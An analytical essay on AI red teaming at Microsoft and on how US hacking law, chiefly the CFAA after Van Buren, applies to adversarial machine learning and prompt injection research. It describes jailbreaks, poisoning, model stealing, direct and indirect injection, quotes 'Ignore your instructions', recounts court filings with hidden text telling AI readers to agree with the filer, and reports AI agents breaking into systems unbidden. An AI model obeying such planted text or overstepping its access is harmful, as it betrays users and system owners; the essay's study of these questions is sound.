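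The likelihood of a successful attack is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works, and a red team measures only the second. Suppose the red team succeeds nine times in ten against a system where a breach would cost $1 million. The expected loss this year is $9,000 if there is a 1 percent chance that a real attacker tries, and $900,000 if an attempt is certain. The red team's result is the same in both cases, so the company has to learn about attackers' motives from another source.

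Even the chance of success is difficult to measure. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne points out that the same attack on an AI system might work once in 100 attempts or 90 times. Testers therefore have to repeat an attack under different conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that people can compare the success rates red teams report only if those rates measure the same thing. Unlike threat modelling, a red team can still prove that a particular attack works on a company's own product.

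"Independent" here means independent of the developers. The red team can still work for the same company, and at Microsoft it does.

Siva Kumar's accounts of which company had the first AI red team also conflict. In 2020 he and his co-authors credited Facebook with the first in industry. But in an April 2025 essay for SC Media, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, he wrote that Microsoft's was the first and dated it to 2018, though elsewhere he has said 2019.

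### From attackers to ordinary users

The 2020 interviews covered only failures caused by malicious attackers. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that at that time he would have described his job as imitating nation-states and other persistent attackers. Then his team got early access to GPT-4, and the tools, methods and list of failures they had built for older models stopped working.

The attackers also changed, because anyone who could type could now try to make a model misbehave. The team added "a teenager with a potty mouth" to its list of adversaries. In the SC Media essay, Siva Kumar reports that his team searched forums where people trade jailbreaks and found that simple role-playing prompts were very common, but found none of the computer-generated strings that researchers had studied. He also found larger models easier to jailbreak than smaller ones, because they are better at following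 instructions, including an attacker's.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which Siva Kumar co-wrote, presents eight lessons from the team's work. The first is to consider what a system can do and where people will use it before choosing an attack. The same weakness may have very different consequences in a model that helps with creative writing and in one that summarises medical records. The second lesson, that breaking an AI system doesn't require gradients, matches what Apruzzese and colleagues found.

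Another lesson is that red teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same questions and measures harms that someone has already defined, while a red team looks for harms that nobody has thought to put in a benchmark. Microsoft has released a tool, PyRIT, that can send many more prompts than people could, but people still have to judge the results. It may take a doctor to judge a medical answer, and an insult may be obvious only to someone who grew up with the language.

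The lessons on harm and security show how broad red teaming had become. In one case the team asked an image generator for pictures of people at work without specifying their gender, to see whether it would make the bosses men and the secretaries women. In another it tested how a chatbot responded to a user in distress. Both tests looked for harms that can occur without an attacker. The team also found a conventional security flaw in a video-processing AI application that used an outdated component. The last lesson is that the work of securing AI will never be complete.

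Siva Kumar defends this breadth in a Microsoft article, where he calls security, responsible AI and AI safety "different facets of the same coin" and says that a product needs one review of all its risks before release. The team's membership has changed accordingly, and by 2026 it included a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. In a talk at the Black Hat MEA security conference in December 2025, he added persuasion and self-replication to the list of harms to test for.

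This wider red teaming covers unintentional as well as intentional failures, but the original argument fits unintentional failures badly because distressed users don't search for the worst case as attackers do. A red team can discover that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice, but to estimate how often it harms these users, a company has to sample ordinary conversations. That is closer to the measurement that Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish from red teaming, and they acknowledge that these harms are difficult to measure.

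### Standards and reassurance

When a company announces that it has red teamed a product, the public learns very little about what it did. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public cases, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what the testers should report. Some experts worked on a model for six or seven months, while crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to choose harms that were easy to produce. The organisation published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases.

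Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) similarly argues that companies invoke red teaming to show they are already dealing with public concerns.

Siva Kumar's own essay gives some support to this criticism. He writes that before a model's release "we ensure it cannot inadvertently do extremely harmful things", such as provide a recipe for spreading botulinum toxin through the air. Red teaming cannot ensure this, because testers who fail to get the recipe have shown only that their own attempts failed. He describes what his team can offer more accurately near the end of the essay, where he says that no system is foolproof.

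Testers found problems in all six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, but none ended in a decision not to release the model. The researchers suggest that conflicts of interest may keep a company's own team from ever recommending against a release, and that outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they found their cases by searching for public reports, and a company that quietly abandons a model has little reason to publish one. The companies also fixed some of the problems, which may have made blocking the releases unnecessary.

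At Microsoft, the red team finds the risks and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. This division lets the red team concentrate on attacking, but the findings protect customers only if the product teams, which have other priorities, act on them.

Feffer and colleagues don't want companies to stop red teaming, since in every case it uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions for each exercise, such as which version of the model the team tested, what resources it had, who will see the report and who must fix the problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism about red teaming and leave its standardisation as an open question. In a CRN interview, *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*, Siva Kumar said that customers now want tools and frameworks instead of high-level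 principles. Customers who want that kind of practical detail should also want to know what a red team did and what it left untested.

### Outside testers

A company's own testers may also miss things. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) summarises the complaint that in-house teams are not diverse enough and prefer the developer's list of harms to one that users might draw up. Siva Kumar largely agrees. In July 2026 he announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, because no internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills the work requires. He wrote that outside expertise is now "essential" in many cases.

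Through EXTRA, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents for research on AI safety and security. The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs don't owe Microsoft a product or a particular result. Microsoft is also using EXTRA to build a network of specialists who will join red teaming where its own staff lack the expertise.

This is a good answer to the complaint about missing knowledge but a weaker one to the complaint about conflicting interests. A native speaker of a language that nobody at Microsoft speaks will notice harms that the team can't, regardless of who pays. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluation by a company's own staff, by contractors and by independent third parties. If Microsoft pays the specialists, they are closest to contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values third-party evaluation because it lacks "commercial and contractual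 entanglement with AI developers".

The university labs are more independent, since Microsoft can't take back a gift because it dislikes a paper. But it can decline to give another, so a lab that hopes for one has a reason to be tactful. The gifts also fund research in general rather than evaluations of Microsoft's products. The specialists will test those products, but the announcement includes no promise that they may publish what they find or delay a release.

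Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare AI companies that choose and pay their own evaluators with banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. The conflict of interest they describe is real, although some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from such a fund.

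EXTRA would not meet their standard, because Microsoft chose the labs and provides the money. But a rule against every connection would go too far. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that excluding everyone with past ties to a leading AI developer would be impractical and undesirable. It matters more who selects the testers, who can end their funding and who decides what they publish. Microsoft could keep paying and still give up some of that control, for example by letting the specialists publish their findings once it has had time to fix the problems. Researchers who test its products without its money or permission are freer to criticise, but they may need legal protection.

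## Hacking law, public policy and AI security research

Researchers who test an AI system in the United States without its owner's permission may be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1984. Its access rule forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Its damage rule forbids intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending a "program, information, code, or command". The act covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a company that has lost at least $5,000 can sue.

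Most attacks on machine learning don't break any technical rule of access, so it is unclear how a law about access applies to them. Siva Kumar has written three papers on this question with legal scholars, mainly Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney.

### The papers of 2018 and 2020

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) asked how a court might treat attacks from the research literature under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Tampering with a model during download looked like a clear violation, and poisoning a hospital's data probably was one too. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a harder case because it was built to learn from strangers, and it is difficult to say when such a system becomes damaged. They also thought the act might cover an altered cheque or a stickered stop sign, because a prosecutor could call the altered image "code" and the bank's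 loss "damage".

The last argument is weak because the act defines damage as harm to the "integrity or availability" of data or a computer system, and a bank's computer still works when the bank pays out too much money.

Model owners could not count on copyright either. When researchers copied models from BigML's online service, the company replied that intellectual property law would deter thieves. Siva Kumar and his co-authors doubted this, because copyright protects the code someone wrote, and a copy trained on a model's answers has different code. Trade secret law helps only owners who took reasonable precautions. A contract binds the customer who agreed to it, but not a stranger who later downloads the copy.

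By 2020 the federal appeal courts disagreed about what "exceeds authorized access" meant. Four of them, covering states such as Texas and Illinois, read it broadly. In their view, people with permission to use a computer broke the law if they used it for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching a policy or the terms of service. Three others, covering New York and California among other states, required the person to get round a technical barrier. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, applied both readings to a paying customer of an image-recognition service whose terms resembled Google's. They reached these conclusions on whether each attack would be a violation:

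| Attack | Access rule, narrow reading | Access rule, broad reading | Damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model stealing, model inversion, membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Reprogramming (making a model do a different task) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering with a model before or during download | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting a flaw in the underlying software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

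Evasion looked lawful everywhere because the attacker only sends a misleading query, which doesn't bypass any barrier or breach the service's terms. Model stealing was riskier under the broad reading because the terms banned reverse engineering and derivative works. Even then, it was only a possible violation, because a court might not accept that terms of service can stop customers from drawing inferences from answers they paid for.

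The result for evasion depends on the terms the authors chose. The 2018 paper noted that banks' terms generally prohibit malicious activity, and under such a clause a doctored cheque would also be a breach. The table also treats evasion and reprogramming differently. In one example of reprogramming, an attacker uses special queries to make a photo service solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Like evasion, this leaves the model unchanged, so it isn't obvious why only reprogramming impairs the system's integrity.

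Siva Kumar and his co-authors predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading and argued that this would improve security, because companies that could not rely on their terms of service would have to build technical protection. Criminals ignore such terms, while researchers read them and may give up a project for fear of prosecution. Companies with real losses could still sue for breach of contract.

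The point about researchers is convincing, but the last point partly weakens it, because a company can also sue a researcher for breach of contract. The researcher would no longer risk prison, but might still abandon the project after receiving a letter from the company's lawyer.

### *Van Buren v. United States*

In the Supreme Court case, a police officer who had permission to use a police database looked up information in it to sell. The buyer was part of an FBI sting. A court convicted him of a felony under the access rule, and the Eleventh Circuit, one of the courts that read the rule broadly, upheld the conviction.

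In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the officer, as Siva Kumar and his co-authors had predicted. The Court described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". If the gate is up, a person can enter that part of the computer without breaking the access rule, even for a bad reason. People exceed their access only when they obtain information from areas, "such as files, folders, or databases", that are closed to them.

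This removed most of the risk in the table's broad column, because an improper purpose is no longer enough for liability. But the Court did not say whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a contract. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* concludes that the ruling did not completely resolve the split.

### Prompt injection and the areas of a language model

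The parts of a language model are harder to tell apart than files and folders. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar address this problem. In a typical chatbot, a filter first checks the user's prompt. The application then adds the operator's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, and passes everything to the model. A second filter checks the answer. An attacker using direct prompt injection types into the same input box as other users.

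People with no permission to use a chatbot, such as someone with a stolen password, break the access rule when they extract information from it. Good motives don't excuse them, because the act requires only intent to gain access, not intent to harm. Most chatbots, however, are open to anyone who signs up. Suppose a customer writes a prompt that makes such a chatbot reveal private training data. If the model is a separate area from the prompt box, the customer may have exceeded their access. If the two are one area, the customer already had access to it.

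Albert and colleagues find two readings of *Van Buren* on this point. Some passages describe exceeding access as "entering" a forbidden area, so the customer is probably safe, like a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks someone inside into telling a secret. Under other passages, it is enough to "obtain information located in" an off-limits area. The customer could then be liable without entering anything, and a simple safety filter might be enough to make information off limits.

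Even the second reading requires the information to be located somewhere. A customer who extracts a system prompt fits the test fairly well, because the prompt is stored text that the operator chose to withhold. Bomb-making instructions that a model writes on request fit badly, because they weren't in any file beforehand. Training data falls between the two, since a model may have memorised it without storing it as a record. The law may therefore treat a leaked system prompt and an ordinary jailbreak differently, although the attacker's technique is the same.

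Albert and colleagues also suggest that more people would be liable if a language model is just a powerful database with no separate areas. The opposite seems to follow from *Van Buren*, because a customer allowed to query the whole database would have no off-limits area to enter.

The damage rule doesn't depend on areas of a computer, but disclosure alone rarely breaks it, because courts have generally held that copying or revealing confidential data leaves the data intact and the system working. In *Pulte Homes*, however, a union's supporters flooded a company with calls and emails, and the Sixth Circuit accepted that this was damage because the company could no longer use its systems properly. By that standard, a prompt that puts a chatbot out of service, or makes it misinform other users, could also cause damage. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the prompt caused the change,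 which may be difficult with a model that also changes as it learns.

The paper exaggerates the risk in one place by misquoting a related provision on people who access a computer without authorisation. It gives the wording as "damage or loss" and infers that the cost of responding to a leak could be enough for liability. The statute says "damage and loss", so the provision would not cover a costly leak that damaged nothing.

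A defendant might also claim free speech protection under the First Amendment, since many injections are plain English. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority sued students under the damage rule over a planned conference talk on how to ride the Boston subway for free. The judge indicated that speaking to an audience was probably not the kind of "transmission" the act meant, but the parties settled before he wrote an opinion. Albert and colleagues think a claim based on a prompt like "Ignore your instructions" would probably fail for similar reasons, though they admit that a court could instead treat the prompt as working like computer code. That seems more likely, because an injection is meant to make a machine act, whereas the students were giving information to people.

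Albert and colleagues support promises by companies not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and they support permanently narrowing the act. Twenty-three AI experts had called for legal and technical protection in March 2024, and more than 350 other people signed a letter in support. As a recent reason for concern, Albert and colleagues cite OpenAI's response when the *New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement. OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts". OpenAI was defending itself and not bringing a hacking claim, but a company might make the same accusation against a researcher.

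### The case that prompt injection is hacking

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, reaches a firmer conclusion in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024). He argues that a chatbot's restrictions are code that limits what a user may obtain, so anyone who deliberately gets around them has bypassed a barrier to access. He compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form to reach records that the site does not show. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, considers SQL injection illegal. Kilovaty cites prompts that end in a string of odd symbols designed to defeat the model's safeguards as evidence of intent, because nobody would type them by accident.

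The comparison works best when the attacker extracts something the operator was keeping secret. But in Kilovaty's main examples, the model generates malicious code, sexual deepfakes, and instructions for making bombs and drugs. He replies that it makes little difference whether the information was stored or generated on request. That may satisfy the requirement to obtain information, but it doesn't identify the closed area the information came from.

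Kilovaty himself raises another difficulty. Kerr argues that bypassing a "real barrier" is a crime but bypassing a "speed bump" is not. If a teenager could write a role-playing prompt that defeats a safeguard, a court may well call the safeguard a speed bump. Kilovaty suggests that the law may have to consider how dangerous the output is instead of how strong the barrier was. This would separate a researcher's harmless test from the production of malware, but it would turn a law about access into one about content. His later law review article, *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025), keeps the conclusion and proposes ways to limit prosecution to serious cases.

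Albert and colleagues also think there is a reasonable case for liability, so the disagreement is mostly about how certain that liability is. Their caution is more justified, because *Van Buren* supports both readings and the Supreme Court was not thinking of language models.

### Who gains access in an indirect injection

An indirect injection usually takes effect when an innocent user asks an AI assistant to read the page or email that contains the hidden text. Albert and colleagues point out that the user, not the attacker, accesses the system, and the user doesn't intend anything improper. To get around this problem for poisoned training data, they consider treating the innocent party as the attacker's tool, but they call the theory novel and doubt that a court would accept it.

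In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, Khanna concludes that the act does not cover such attacks. The attacker writes only on their own page, and the assistant opens only what it has permission to open, so neither bypasses an access restriction. Khanna proposes widening "exceeds authorized access" to cover cases where someone compels a system to act outside its user's wishes.

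The gap exists under the access rule but is smaller under the damage rule, which does not require the attacker to access anything. Khanna mentions hidden instructions for an assistant to delete backup directories. Deleting backups is plainly damage, and courts have held that someone who placed a cookie on another person's computer knowingly caused a transmission. A prosecutor would have to show that hidden English text is a "command" and that the attacker, not the innocent user, caused it to reach the computer. Neither point is certain, but both are easier to argue than access.

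In August 2026, an appeal court ruled on who gains access when an AI assistant acts for a user. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose assistant shops on Amazon for its users, and in March a district court had barred the assistant from the site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the appeal court lifted the order because the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and the user was the one accessing Amazon.

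This may help someone who plants an indirect injection, since the person accessing the system is again the user. But the reasoning could also work against the attacker. If the assistant is only a tool, it matters who is directing it, and after a successful injection the user no longer is. The court did not have to consider this, because Perplexity's users had asked for what the assistant did. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), stresses that the ruling is preliminary and depends on the product's design. The assistant worked through the user's own computer, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

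### Prosecutors, lawsuits and bills since 2022

The strongest protection for researchers so far came from the Justice Department, which announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for "good-faith security research" (Robertson, *Justice department cfaa hacking law guideline limits security research*). It also told prosecutors not to bring charges only for breaking a website's terms of service. Albert and colleagues object that the department could change this policy at any time. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

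Companies have sued over prompt injection. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical information, accused its competitor Pathway Medical of violating the CFAA with stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections. It later brought similar suits against Veracity Health and Doximity. OpenEvidence dropped the first suit after Doximity bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), and it settled with Veracity that autumn. Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026.

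These endings leave the main question without a final judgment. The Pathway case might not have settled it anyway, because someone who logs in with stolen credentials has no permission at all, so the court would not have needed to decide what counts as an area.

In August 2026, a Connecticut judge punished a prompt injection under court rules that require people to file documents in good faith, rather than under the CFAA, the federal hacking law. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe a man who represented himself in court and filed motions with hidden white text telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The judge, who was reading on paper, noticed the odd gaps.

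By October 2026 the public argument had moved to AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) looks too narrow for these incidents, because prosecutors must prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who helped develop the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research, said he would not bring a CFAA charge under current law. Some lawyers want AI companies to face charges after repeated incidents. If Congress widens the act for this purpose, it will need to avoid covering researchers as well, since they usually know that the owner has not invited them.

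A bipartisan bill in Congress also addresses model stealing, under the name distillation. It would develop federal guidance on stopping foreign competitors from training their models on the outputs of American ones (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance fits the 2020 paper's argument that companies should rely on technical protection instead of their terms of service.

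### Who pays when AI fails

Hacking law deals with the attacker, but the book's sixth chapter focuses more on the company that left its system open, and claims that features pay better than security. The 2020 interviews fit this claim but don't prove it, because most organisations that neglected the problem also knew very little about the attacks.

Leaving a model undefended can make commercial sense even for a company that understands the danger. Raff and colleagues calculated that a hardened model may cost its owner more than the attacks would. But their calculations include harm to other people only if the owner has to pay for it.

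In a 2018 paper, Siva Kumar and his co-authors imagine that an attacker fools a drone's image recognition and the drone injures someone. The manufacturer might not be held liable. It took the model from academic researchers, moved it to another company's toolkit and ran it on a commercial cloud, so it is hard to say whose component failed. Courts would also have no industry standard for judging whether the manufacturer was careless. The paper therefore asks researchers to agree on benchmarks for attacks and defences, and to design systems that keep enough evidence for an investigation.

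Khanna wants companies that deploy AI agents to owe a duty of reasonable care against indirect injection. As a precedent, Khanna cites the clothing company Guess's 2003 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over the company's failure to guard customers against attacks such as SQL injection. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, whereas OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". A sensible duty would cover what a company can control, such as whether an agent that reads strangers' emails can also send money.

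The book relies partly on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for its wider claim that governments and companies neglect AI security. The commission may still be right, but its support is weaker evidence than it appears because its *Key Considerations* drew on Siva Kumar's own 2019 paper, so its agreement with the book is not fully independent.

Better security also has a political downside, which Siva Kumar has pointed out since 2018. That year, he and his co-authors wrote that dissidents in a totalitarian state should be able to evade face recognition with specially printed glasses. The later paper on the politics of adversarial machine learning developed this into the argument about masked protesters. Legal protection for good-faith research would do little for such people, because they are trying to avoid a camera rather than improve it. In the United States, the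 narrow reading of the CFAA helps them more, because wearing the glasses does not bypass any access restriction.
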